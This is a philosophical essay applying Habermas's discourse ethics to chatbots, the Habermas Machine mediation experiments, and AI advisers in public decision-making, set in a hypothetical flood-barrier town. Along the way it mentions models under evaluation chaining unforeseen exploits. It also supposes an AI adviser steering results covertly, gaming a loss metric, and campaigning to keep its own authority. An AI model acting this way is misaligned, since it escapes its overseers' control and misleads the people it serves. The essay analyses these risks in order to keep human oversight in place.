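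His reason is that each of Habermas's three validity claims rests on a relation to something outside language. The woman at the pond has seen ice break, shares a village with the boy and is frightened for him. These relations support her claims to truth, rightness and sincerity. A chatbot could produce the same warning, but its statements about ice would come from other people's descriptions. It isn't the boy's neighbour, and it feels no fear for him that its later behaviour could confirm. In Habermas's terms, it has no place in a shared lifeworld, the background of meanings and practices that speakers hold in common.

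Habermas rejected the comparison of minds with computers because it leaves out how people learn to think by growing up among others. Monti observes that this objection applies less neatly to language models than to ordinary programs, because language models learn from an enormous record of human conversation. But he thinks a system that learns from this record still hasn't lived among the people who produced it.

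People who argue in earnest expect one another to change course when they hear a good reason. A chatbot will correct an error or adopt another tone, but its developers set its guidelines and often don't disclose them. Monti says that if they ban a word, the chatbot can't use it and can't contest or revise the ban.

Monti concludes that chatbots, which he calls "linguistic machines", influence people without reciprocity. The baker may finish a conversation convinced that his attachment to the shop is mere sentiment. If he makes a good point in return, the chatbot may write that he has convinced it, but on Monti's account it cannot be convinced. Habermas wanted people to interpret their needs together, and in this conversation only the baker has needs or can reconsider them.

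The 2026 paper adds a political danger. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people with rich or half-formed values adopt an institution's ready-made version and reason from that. Suppose the model calls the farms a "retention area" in thousands of conversations. Residents might gradually stop using the words the farmers would choose to describe their loss, without having read anything false. Monti thinks companies and governments could dominate people in this way. The research he cites shows that the values chatbots express shift erratically with context and that developers and skilled users can steer them, but it doesn't show that people's own vocabulary changes in response.

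### What better explanations would add

Monti gives some credit to explainable AI, a field that develops ways of showing why a system produced an answer. A chatbot explains little if it responds to "why?" with another plausible paragraph. If it showed which sources from its training mattered most, and how, the user could examine the basis for the answer and would be treated as someone who is owed an explanation. Both would bring the exchange closer to a dialogue.

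Monti thinks the gap remains because people, though they often explain themselves badly, can point to something they have seen or felt. In his view, chatbots have no such experience, so even a perfectly accurate account of how a chatbot arrived at a sentence would not explain why it held the sentence to be true.

The difference matters more for some claims than for others. Suppose the model estimates that the farms would be under a metre of water, and a tool traces the estimate to three engineering reports. The baker can read the reports or take them to an engineer, so he no longer has to rely on the model's word. If the model calls the plan fair, and the tool traces that opinion to forty newspaper editorials, he learns where the opinion came from but not why the plan would be fair. A human adviser might do no better, since someone defending her life's work can sincerely misreport her reasons.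 If Monti's comparison assumes that people generally know their own reasons, it overestimates them.

### Which premises would survive a different machine

In 2024 Monti wrote that language models have no "actions" to display beyond their writing. That was true of the chatbots of the time, but Fenoglio discusses models embedded in software that lets them use tools, keep a memory and act on their surroundings. In one incident he mentions, disclosed in July 2026, models under evaluation reached their objective by chaining exploits that nobody had foreseen. He denies that this made them agents, because people had set the objective and had to answer for the breach. Still, the models did something beyond writing, and others can compare what they did with what they wrote.

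A model could also receive hourly readings from the gauge at the bridge and use them to correct its forecasts. Its claims about the river would then be no more second-hand than those of a hydrologist who works from the same readings and has never visited the town. The premise about truth therefore applies mainly to systems that have only text.

The banned word is a weaker example than it looks. The law may forbid a town clerk to mention certain matters, yet she remains a speaker, because she can argue that the law is wrong and might get it changed. A language model can also write an argument against a ban, but there is usually no procedure by which its argument could change the rule. Developers could create one, for instance by letting a model propose amendments to its guidelines and adopting those that survived review, so this premise depends on how companies run their systems.

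To meet Monti's demands, a system would have to change its conduct in response to sound objections rather than give way to any objection. Suppose residents put 200 objections to the model, half of them sound. If it revises the plan after 80 of the sound objections and 75 of the unsound ones, it is responding mostly to pressure. If it revises the plan after 80 of the sound ones and only 5 of the unsound ones, it is responding to reasons in every way that residents can observe. The revision must also last. A conversation normally leaves the underlying model unchanged, so a chatbot may concede to the baker that page six is wrong and give the librarian the old figure an hour later.

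A system that passed both tests would meet the requirement that speakers change their conduct in response to reasons. It would also have given much of the evidence of good faith that the baker could ask of a human adviser. But it wouldn't pay the flood tax or live beside the people who do, and the tests wouldn't show whether it felt anything. These premises about social life and inner life apply to artificial speakers in general, not just today's.

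Fenoglio thinks that no such test could settle the question, because his criterion is "not behavioral but positional". To stand behind a claim, a speaker must be in a position where others can challenge it, sanction it and make it bear the consequences. High scores can't put a machine in that position, though he leaves open whether future institutions could.

### Capriati's case for admitting machines

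Capriati (2024) takes a more welcoming view in *Ricercare l'intesa con una macchina* ("Seeking understanding with a machine"). The essay appeared alongside Monti's first paper in the journal issue *Discourse Ethics to the Test of ICTs* (Crosato, 2024).

Capriati considers only machines whose behaviour people can neither fully predict nor fully explain afterwards, because there is no understanding to seek with a device we already know completely. He then addresses the objection that machines don't understand anything, which John Searle illustrated by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but follows instructions for returning correct Chinese answers, so that others wrongly believe he understands the language. Capriati borrows the replies that a machine might copy the nerve activity of a Chinese speaker's brain, and that we also judge other people's understanding only by their behaviour. In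 his view, anyone who wants to exclude machines has to prove that they can't understand.

The reply about other people has some force, since the baker can't look into a human adviser's mind either. But a lack of proof that machines can't understand is not evidence that a particular machine does. Capriati's entry criterion has a stranger problem, because the adviser could predict the baker's reactions to a thousand drafts. If predictability makes something a mere tool, the baker would become the adviser's tool once those predictions were good enough.

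Capriati also faces the objection that only those with an interest at stake belong in the discourse. He proposes to replace interests with goals, which machines can pursue without being conscious. This makes admission too easy. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, and an opponent of the barrier could write 5,001 programs with the goal of stopping it. (D) requires that everyone affected could agree, so those programs could block the town's decision, which would be absurd. The farmer's interest counts because things can go badly for him, not just because he has a goal.

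His last worry is that people and machines need to translate between their languages, so their agreement would rest on rules of translation instead of shared speech. He answers with Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one user can understand is impossible, so a machine can't have a wholly private one. Fenoglio draws the opposite lesson from Wittgenstein, arguing that if using words correctly depends on a shared practice of correction, a system can produce the right words without following any rule. The two disagree about whether being corrected by people is enough to make a machine part of that practice, and Wittgenstein's argument doesn't settle the question.

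Capriati's proposal becomes more plausible if contributing reasons doesn't require being a party to the agreement. A hydrologist from another country can improve the town's discussion without having a vote. A machine with no interests of its own could do the same, as long as its reasons don't depend on who offers them.

### Arguments without an author

Somebody pushes an unsigned sheet under the baker's door. The writer has calculated that 2,500 households paying 300 euros a year for 25 years will contribute 18.75 million euros, but the barrier will cost 24 million according to the council's budget. The baker can check the multiplication and look up the budget. He now has a good reason to ask about the missing 5.25 million, whether the writer was a neighbour, a rival builder or a language model.

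Habermas held that readers understand a text only if they grasp why its author felt justified in writing it. Monti sees a difficulty here, because readers of a machine's text can proceed only "as if" the author had reasons. That is enough for the unsigned sheet. In a passage Monti quotes, Habermas says that people understand reasons only by taking them seriously and evaluating them. The baker does this without needing to know anything about the author.

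Other sentences need more than a careful reader:

| What the baker reads | What he needs in order to rely on it |
|---|---|
| 2,500 × 300 × 25 = 18.75 million | A check of the sum |
| Water will stand a metre deep on the farms | Evidence, or a source with a good record |
| Flooding the farms is fair if the town pays | Reasons that he and the farmers could share |
| I am sorry about your shop | Someone who feels it and acts accordingly |
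| The farmers will get their money within thirty days | Someone whom the promise binds |

He can rely on a source with a good record without treating it as a speaker, as he does with the river gauge, and a machine's forecasts can earn the same kind of trust. An apology is different because it is supposed to express a feeling. If the model has no feelings, its "I am sorry" expresses nothing, and if it has some, nobody knows how to confirm that. A promise creates an obligation, so someone must owe it. The council can bind itself through a machine, as a bank does when its software approves a loan, but then the council has made the promise, and the farmers can take the council to court.

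A reader also can't always judge a factual argument independently of its author. A sum on one sheet is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but ten pages that a machine selected from a thousand drafts may mislead him through what they omit, even if the machine has no intentions and therefore can't act in bad faith.

Monti proposed in 2024 that people answer for what machines write. He drew partly on Habermas's remarks about animals, which take part in our lives although only we can bear the responsibilities involved. Under his proposal, AI text may enter public debate if people disclose where it came from and are ready to defend its claims. Monti wants especially thorough disclosure in formal political procedures, because citizens are supposed to be the authors of their laws.

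He spreads this responsibility among company owners, developers, users and those who share the text. That is fair, but it doesn't help the baker much, who needs one person to ask about page six. The town could ask its own engineer to sign the ten pages. She could defend the figures and sincerely say she believes them, though she couldn't vouch for the machine's sincerity. If the argument were beyond her too, by signing she would only be deferring to the machine publicly.

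### The Habermas Machine

A machine might avoid some of these problems if it argued for nothing and only helped people to find out where they agreed. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this idea with a system from Google DeepMind that they named the Habermas Machine. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes how it worked:

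1. Members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicted from each member's opinion how he or she would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and members then ranked the statements it returned.
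5. Members criticized the winning statement, the system drafted revisions, and they ranked those too.
6. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

One question took about 15 minutes. To choose a draft, the system could use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others, and a further rule applies if no draft meets that condition.

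The research involved 5,734 participants. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, so many still favoured the human version. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine produced them in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. When the researchers removed parts of the system, the results suggested that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

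Groups were less divided after the mediated exchange. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues report that simply sharing opinions had no such effect, so the statements themselves seem to have made the difference. The reasons may have been clearer in the statements, or people may have moved towards a text because it was presented as the group's view. Neither the preference nor the convergence shows that the groups' opinions became better founded.

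Later critics mostly attacked the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's communicative autonomy. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of discourse, not as the goal around which deliberation should be structured. That reading is hard to reconcile with Habermas's view that agreement is the built-in goal of speech. But Volpe's worry doesn't depend on it, because Habermas valued agreement for the reasons that produce it, while the machine searches for wording that people will endorse, much as the adviser did when she sent draft 733.

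This kind of search may favour vague sentences. The baker and the farmers could all endorse "the town should protect everyone fairly" while expecting opposite things from it. Researchers could test whether members had agreed only on the wording by asking them what a statement they had just endorsed implies for a specific case, such as whether the farms should take the water.

*A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes* (Spang and Coeckelbergh), an e-letter to the journal *Science*, argues that the machine should consider how much the outcome affects each participant. In a group of four shopkeepers and one farmer, a majority count can select the shopkeepers' statement every time, although they stand to lose a few hundred euros a year and she may lose her fields. In the 2024 experiments, the machine first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers,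 and after the critiques it gave minorities more than their share. But this extra weight went to minorities because they were outnumbered, whether or not they were badly affected.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that designers can change the counting rule, for example to amplify minorities. A predecessor of the machine used several rules, from weighing all preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Palomo Hernández (2025), whose criticism *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also summarizes, argues that every such choice builds in a view of what deliberation is for. This is also true of human committees. A town could at least debate the counting rule before using the machine, because the rule is explicit, whereas it could hardly debate how a language model picks its words.

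### Whether a mediator avoids the problem of unequal speakers

Mediation is much less demanding for the weaker party than argument is. The baker doesn't have to follow 500 steps to decide whether a statement expresses his opinion, and he knows his opinion better than any machine does. The AI mediator doesn't have to be sincere or keep a promise, because its draft becomes a claim only when people adopt it as theirs. The objection that a machine isn't a speaker is therefore much weaker when the machine only mediates.

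The superior reasoner still keeps some advantage. Suppose eight of the 32 drafts would be acceptable to the whole group, and one of them leans slightly towards the barrier. A mediator that always returned that draft could steer the town towards the barrier over twenty questions without anyone objecting to a single statement. The council could publish all the drafts with their predicted rankings, and compare the predictions with how members ranked the drafts they saw. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of the result, and they call for monitoring tools.

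A more basic limitation is that members write to the machine, not to one another. The baker and the farmer each submit an opinion and read a statement that combines the two opinions, but neither has to answer the other's objection. Tessler, Evans and colleagues assume live discussion takes place elsewhere. Without that discussion, the procedure is closer to a sophisticated poll than to discourse in Habermas's sense.

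Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave AI a smaller role. While two people discussed a divisive political subject online, an AI assistant suggested to one of them how to phrase messages. That person could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. The partner reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Their positions on policy did not change. Such an assistant could still influence what people say, but a person sends each message and can be asked to defend it.

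*Habermolt* (2026) takes the opposite approach and delegates deliberation to AI representatives. The reason is that even with an AI mediator, participants must read, write and come back as the discussion evolves, so their attention limits how much they can take part. The baker's representative might negotiate with the farmers' representatives all night and agree to terms the baker would have accepted. But he would not have heard what the farmers said or had the chance to change his mind in response. He could read the transcript before approving the result, but that would take much of the time the representative was supposed to save.

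## Legitimate rule when citizens cannot judge the reasons

If a representative negotiates all night and agrees only to terms the baker would have accepted, the baker seems to get what he wanted without having to discuss anything. The discourse principle (D) may appear to allow this, because under it a norm is valid if everyone affected *could* agree to it. If the adviser correctly works out the terms that all the residents and farmers would settle on after a month of discussion, the council could adopt those terms tomorrow without holding the discussion.

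### Predicted agreement and actual agreement

Habermas thought that people have to actually hold the discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant (U) to describe how real people test or establish norms by arguing with one another, not to serve as a thought experiment for generating norms. He criticized John Rawls for designing the norms of a good society "on the drafting table" and then judging actual societies by them, because that task belongs to citizens.

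In 1983 Habermas gave two reasons for requiring real participation. The first, which he made against Kant, is that people misread each other's interests. The second is that people interpret their own needs using values they share with others, so they can't revise those interpretations entirely alone.

The first ground becomes weaker as the adviser improves, because an adviser who predicts people accurately isn't misreading them. The second is harder to dismiss. At the start of the month, the baker wants the water kept out of his shop. Then a farmer describes moving sixty cows in the dark, and the baker tells her about the winter after the last flood, when he had no income and owed money to half the street. He realizes he could put up with a wet floor but not another winter like that. A fund that paid shopkeepers within a week of a flood would spare him that, and the town could then build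 a lower barrier that put less water on the farms.

The adviser might foresee even this change of mind. But if the council acts on her forecast instead of holding the conversation, the baker never changes his mind. He gets a lower barrier than he wants, for reasons he has never heard, and it is little comfort to him that a discussion would have led him to accept it.

The same distinction applies in medicine. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would consent to an operation still has to ask him, and if she doesn't, proving that he would have consented is no excuse. She may rely on a prediction only if he can't answer, for example because he is unconscious. Habermas concedes that people in a discussion may speak for those who are absent. The medical case suggests limiting this concession to those who can't speak for themselves, such as people not yet born. It would then not cover the farmers,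 who can.

Often there is no single agreement to predict. Suppose the farmers would accept any payment above 3,000 euros a hectare, and the residents would pay up to 7,000. Both groups could agree to any figure in between, so an adviser who announces 3,100 has settled a conflict in the residents' favour.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, illustrate a related problem with seven voters and three options. In the town's terms, four voters rank the barrier first, higher banks second and doing nothing last. Two prefer higher banks, then doing nothing, then the barrier. One prefers doing nothing, then higher banks, then the barrier. If each voter names only a favourite, the barrier wins. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, higher banks beat the barrier by nine points to eight. Even an adviser who knew everybody's ranking would have to choose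 a counting method, and that choice would decide the result.

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that people should treat a computed "collective will" as a compass, never as a binding decision. They recall a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country.

The philosopher Christopher McMahon doubts that a joint judgement can be coherently required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection is that if a norm becomes valid only through everyone's collective verdict, each participant has to wait for the others and has no reason to judge the norm for himself. If it is enough for their separate verdicts to agree, a survey could establish that, and an accurate forecast could presumably replace the survey. The baker's change of mind suggests a position between the two. He judges for himself, but his judgement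 depends on what he has heard from the farmer and on what she thought of his reply.

The adviser therefore needs to learn things from the residents that aren't in the river records. Interviews would give her some of this, but Revel and Pénigaud point out that the preferences people express depend on which options they see and on whether they answer publicly or in secret. The baker knows more about his own fears than the adviser does, but he did not know that a fund would satisfy him until the farmer made him think about what he had feared. Part of what the adviser needs to know doesn't exist until the residents talk to each other.

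### Three models of experts and politics

In 1963 Habermas distinguished three ways experts and politicians can work together. *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager 2007) summarizes them by who dominates whom.

Two of the models correspond to the decisionism and technocracy that Habermas attacked. Under decisionism, politicians dominate, so the council sets the goal of keeping the lower streets dry and the adviser designs a barrier. Under technocracy, experts dominate, so the adviser reports that the river makes a barrier the only option and the council has nothing left to decide.

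In the pragmatistic model, which Habermas preferred, each side corrects the other and neither dominates. The adviser reports that protecting the lowest street accounts for 10 million of the 24 million euros. The council asks whether the town wants to pay that much or would rather help the shops move uphill, and the answer changes what she studies next. Habermas thought this exchange had to pass through public debate, because politicians can't guess what the public needs.

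Sager tested the models on alcohol prevention in Switzerland, where the cantons have wide powers to design their own policies. His survey found that cantons dominated by administrators had broad and adequate policy designs, while cantons where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more. The best arrangement was a dominant administration with close ties to scientists, which looks more like technocracy than the model Habermas preferred. But Sager measured the quality of policies, and citizens may have had no part in making even a good alcohol policy. There is also no reason to think that Swiss officials outclassed politicians by as much as the adviser outclasses the council.

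In the pragmatistic model, a gap that large damages communication from the adviser to the residents. They can still tell her what they need, but she may be unable to explain why only a barrier would provide it. On such points the council can only approve what she proposes, so the town ends up with technocracy even if nobody wanted it.

### Lafont on blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, makes the best-known recent objection to such arrangements in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. She calls an arrangement a shortcut if it spares citizens the work of convincing one another by expecting them to defer blindly to other people's decisions. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she argues that nobody who relies on such deference is defending self-government in any plausible sense.

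Lafont criticizes both rule by experts and lottocracy, in which randomly selected citizens make the laws. These citizens reason no better than the baker, so her objection does not depend on a gap in ability. It applies whenever some people decide and the rest have to go along with whatever they decide.

*How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become Before …*, a reply to her, quotes a further warning that public opinion would drift away from the laws over time, but argues that institutions could largely avoid both problems. The drift would probably be faster, though, with an adviser who keeps improving. After twenty years of the adviser's decisions, the residents might live under rules they can't explain to their children, and a farmer who has never understood why the gates must open might jam them.

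Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. The bus driver's deference might count as informational when he accepts the adviser's figures for the depth of the water without checking them. It might be reflective if he adopted her view of what the farmers deserve without thinking about it, and political if he had to obey her decisions with no means of changing them. He could defer in any one of these ways without the other two.

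Critics object that Lafont asks too much of citizens. Thomas Christiano points out in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* that people in a society with a division of labour are often ignorant of politics and decide on slim grounds. Linares (2023) argues in *Democracia sin atajos* ("Democracy without shortcuts") that Lafont overlooks the virtues of deferring to people who know more and suspending judgement. Linares has a point, since a driver who admits that he can't assess a barrier's foundations behaves more responsibly than one who invents an opinion about them.

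However, this defends only his reliance on her figures, not his having no means of changing her decisions. Lafont's *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020) uses the contrast with blind deference to identify a minimal condition for self-government. On this reading, Lafont's objection requires that citizens keep some control over the people they rely on, not that every citizen master hydrology.

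### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The American philosopher David Estlund examined the most direct argument for letting the adviser rule. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) reconstructs the argument as follows. Some political decisions are better than others regardless of how people reach them, and some people are better at recognizing the good ones, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Estlund calls rule by those who know "epistocracy".

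Estlund thinks the argument wrongly moves from knowledge to authority. He calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy", a term Rost (2026) cites in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A dietitian may know exactly what someone should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to take the cake off their plate. He holds that power over other people needs a justification they could reasonably accept, and that they can reasonably distrust any group that claims to know best.

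Such suspicion should fade if the adviser's record is excellent and nobody finds any bias. Estlund's point would still hold, because even a dietitian with a perfect record has no right to take someone's cake away. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff, whom Rost also cites, reaches a similar conclusion without doubting that experts know more.

The comparison with the dietitian is weak in one respect, because the baker's diet is mostly his own business, while the height of the barrier affects everyone, so some people will end up imposing a decision on others. If the adviser has no right to impose her decision on the residents, a majority of residents needs some right to impose theirs on the farmers. Habermas answers that the farmers took part in making the decision and can try to change it, but this justifies the decision only to the extent that they have a real chance of changing it.

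### Danaher on opaque algorithms

Danaher applies Estlund's concern to what he calls "algocracy", government organized around computer algorithms. He separates two complaints about it. People object that such systems collect their data in secret, but a system could use everybody's data with their consent and still decide in ways that nobody understands. Danaher thinks this second problem, opacity, is at least as serious. His argument is short:

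1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, with unrelated products side by side. The workers understand that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could become similar. He argues that when a system has power over people, knowing its general purpose isn't enough, and they must be able to examine the factors it relies on.

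Suppose an algorithm opens the floodgates and floods a farm. The farmer learns little from hearing that this minimized the expected damage. If she finds out that the calculation counted the school but left out her barn, she can object to that omission, even if she could never follow the calculation.

Danaher doubts two remedies. The first is to have officials review the algorithm's decisions. Some systems would be too complex for them, and where officials did understand, everyone else would depend on them, which would bring back epistocracy. The second is to give people their own AI assistants. Danaher notes that in teams of humans and chess computers, top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. If a partnership works best when the person defers, an assistant won't restore that person's understanding.

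Even so, he doesn't recommend dismantling the systems. Tax agencies that lack staff can use them to detect evasion, and a carefully designed algorithm might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. His conclusion is moderately pessimistic. He expects better results and perhaps fairer procedures, but also a loss of human control and understanding.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads rulers to violate duties they owe the public, and an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties. This seems right about the algorithm, but the council that uses it still has duties to the public. The farmer can demand an explanation from the council, and a council that has bought a system it can't explain has made itself unable to do its duty.

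*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also focuses on who answers for decisions. It argues that algorithmic rule without justifications, identifiable authors and a real chance of reconsideration becomes "governance by no one", and that even correct decisions then look arbitrary. This is a sociological claim about what people will recognize as legitimate, whereas Habermas asked whether they would have good reason to do so. The answers can differ, because residents may happily accept an adviser who is cheating them.

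Rost also distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that is too difficult for people to follow. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, although its developer kept its workings secret. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, so disclosure would have made it intelligible. Other reasoning might exceed human comprehension even if fully disclosed. Disclosure rules and better tools for inspecting AI systems can help with secrecy and technical opacity, but they cannot enable people to follow such reasoning.

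### The case for rule by the more competent

Instrumentalists hold that political procedures get their legitimacy from their results. Their case against Habermas is strongest when lives are at stake. Suppose thirty people would die over a generation if the residents' choice of barrier were built, but only three if the adviser's were. The additional twenty-seven would include children who had no vote and adults who voted against the weaker design. Someone who defends the residents' right to choose must explain why that right justifies the additional deaths.

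Habermas can't reply that results don't matter, because in a 2006 address he described the deliberative model as claiming an "epistemic dimension" for democratic procedures, meaning that discussion is supposed to improve what people decide. An instrumentalist can accept this and argue that if discussion is valuable because it leads to good answers, people should give it up when something else leads to better ones.

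One answer is to judge procedures by their fairness as well as their results. Danaher prefers this view, observing that a pure instrumentalist might have to approve of treating witnesses cruelly if this made verdicts more accurate. But as he also notes, an instrumentalist could count the witnesses' suffering among the results, so this answer probably won't change anyone's mind.

Another way to answer the instrumentalist is to accept the standard and ask who would apply it. Rost considers the instrumentalist's argument the strongest case for government by AI, but he argues that it leads to a regress. People need a way to measure results to know whether the adviser's rule is good, and they need to know that their measure captures what they care about. If the adviser reasons far better than they do, she may be the only one who can tell whether it does.

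For example, if the town judged her by insured flood losses, she could reduce them by sending more water onto uninsured fields. The residents could add the fields to the measure once they noticed, but she would see the gaps in the new measure before they did. Her decisions also change the river, so nobody can observe what would have happened without her.

The regress is less troubling when the aim is simple and everyone shares it. Nobody in the town wants anyone to drown, and people can count the drowned without her help. The thirty deaths are therefore a strong reason to give her advice on safety great weight, and perhaps to let her make some decisions in an emergency. But they don't support letting her decide how much the farmers should lose to keep the shops dry, because the residents and farmers disagree about what a good result would be.

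### Deciding to defer

People who can't judge a decision may still be able to judge a proposal to leave it to someone else. Suppose the town discusses the following rule:

- When the river rises above four metres at the bridge, the adviser may operate the flood gates for 48 hours.
- She may flood only fields whose owners have signed a contract.
- The council can stop her at any time.

The baker couldn't check the calculations behind a gate order at three in the morning. But he can understand this rule and the reasons for it. For example, the river rises faster than a council can meet, and the adviser has forecast it well. If he and the farmers accept the rule for those reasons, they agree in Habermas's strict sense, though their shared reasons are about the delegation, not the individual orders.

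Agreement can legitimate a limited authority whose terms people understand, even if they don't understand everything the authority does. The final step of the argument for impossibility, that agreement across a vast gap in reasoning ability legitimates nothing, is therefore false as stated.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports this. It holds that an authority is legitimate if people can better act on reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Residents who want to leave before a flood might choose the right moment 70 times in 100 on their own and 95 times by following the adviser. They can follow her without knowing how she does it, though Rost notes that they must be able to assess her record.

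Central banks are a familiar example of delegated authority. Legislators who couldn't set interest rates themselves can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that such delegation is legitimate only with a clear, limited mandate and transparency about how the bank uses it.

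The delegation's legitimacy depends largely on its limits. The town could also vote to let the adviser decide everything, and the baker would understand that rule. But under (U), people must accept a norm's foreseeable consequences, and nobody could foresee what an unlimited delegation would lead to. Today's residents also could not legitimately bind their children to it for ever, because the children would then live under rules they could neither make nor change.

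Rost's main objection is that supervision may fail all at once. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. Suppose a town has three such checks on its adviser, and each misses a serious abuse one time in five. If the checks work independently, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if they all depend on someone being able to understand what the adviser is doing, they may all miss it together, up to 20 per cent of the time. So at least one check should work without that ability, such as a gauge that anyone can read or a contract that either covers a field or doesn't.

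### The flood-barrier vote in three versions

In the first version of the vote, the adviser only informs. She tells the town how deep the water would be on the farms with and without a barrier, what each design would cost and how sure she is. The residents and farmers discuss what would be fair and then vote. The decision can be legitimate despite her greater ability, provided others can test her figures and she doesn't leave out what would turn people against a design she favours.

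In the second version, she also recommends the barrier. The Wisconsin court relied on the difference between recommending and deciding when it held that a COMPAS score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost doubts that this difference would hold if the gap in ability were extreme, because it depends on judges who can still form an independent opinion.

The adviser's success could erode the difference between advising and deciding without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the council rejects 20 of her first 100 recommendations and later finds that it was right to reject only 3 of them. It would be foolish to keep rejecting her recommendations at that rate. After ten years it might reject one a year, and a newcomer to the town would find it hard to say why the adviser did not simply make the decisions herself.

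The town could slow this down by asking her to separate her forecasts from her views about fairness. She might recommend a design for each of several aims, such as the least damage overall or the least damage to any one household, and leave the choice among them to the vote. The council should also have to explain in its own words why it adopts a recommendation, because telling the farmers only that the adviser is usually right does not explain why they should take the water.

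In the third version, the town authorizes her to decide whether to build the barrier, and its only later control is the power to dismiss her. That power protects the town much less here than under the rule about the gates, because nobody can undo what she has done. A gate order lasts for hours, and the council can stop the adviser before she gives another. If she decides to build the barrier, the town can dismiss her the following week but will still have the barrier, the debt and the water on the farms.

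The vote to authorize her would still carry some weight, because residents might reasonably prefer her judgement to another ten years of quarrelling. But the farmers could reasonably refuse to let anyone make a final decision about what they must give up based on reasons they can't assess. Once the town had chosen the aim and agreed with the farmers on payment, she could decide technical matters such as where to put the foundations.

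### What the power to dismiss the adviser is worth

Suppose the town limits her authority to the gates and votes every five years on whether to renew it. Before each vote, she explains why she should stay, so persuasively that the residents would keep her 98 per cent of the time if she deserved it and 95 per cent of the time if she didn't. If they were 90 per cent sure of her beforehand, a vote to keep her should make them only slightly more sure. If she stopped deserving the post, they would take an average of twenty votes, or a hundred years, to dismiss her.

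Now suppose that she may not campaign, and that her authority lapses unless her forecasts have met a standard the town set in advance. The standard is crude, so the town would keep a good adviser 85 per cent of the time and a bad one 40 per cent of the time. A renewal would raise the residents' confidence in her from 90 to 95 per cent, and they would get rid of a bad adviser after about eight years on average. They would sometimes lose a good one, which could be harmful in a wet decade. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad adviser could do, which is another reason to keep her powers limited.

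Preventing her from campaigning seems to violate Habermas's rule that nobody with something relevant to say may be excluded. But she would be speaking about her own power, and we don't let even fair-minded judges decide cases in which they have an interest. The town can let her answer factual questions in writing and leave the argument for renewal to residents who support her. This arrangement will hurt the town if nobody else can state the only good argument for keeping her, but the town could not distinguish that argument from an equally impressive bad one.

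Rost stipulates that people who hold the power to override an authority must be able to use it with the abilities they have. A town would fail this test if its residents had to refute the adviser before they could dismiss her. It would pass if a third of them could suspend her without giving a reason and only a majority could renew her authority.

The Roman republic limited its dictators to six months in office. In 458 BC Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost points out that such men lived among people who expected them to give up power and could punish them if they didn't. A human adviser would face some of that pressure, but an artificial one might not care what other people thought, so the residents would have to rely on being able to switch it off.

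The residents would also have to be able to manage without the adviser's help. The town could run the gates and pumps itself for two weeks every spring. This would keep its staff in practice and let residents compare their own results with the adviser's, which would give them some of the evidence that Raz's theory requires. They would probably do a little worse than she does, and a few cellars would flood. But two weeks of ordinary weather would not show how they would cope with a hundred-year flood, when they would need her most and so be least willing to try managing without her.
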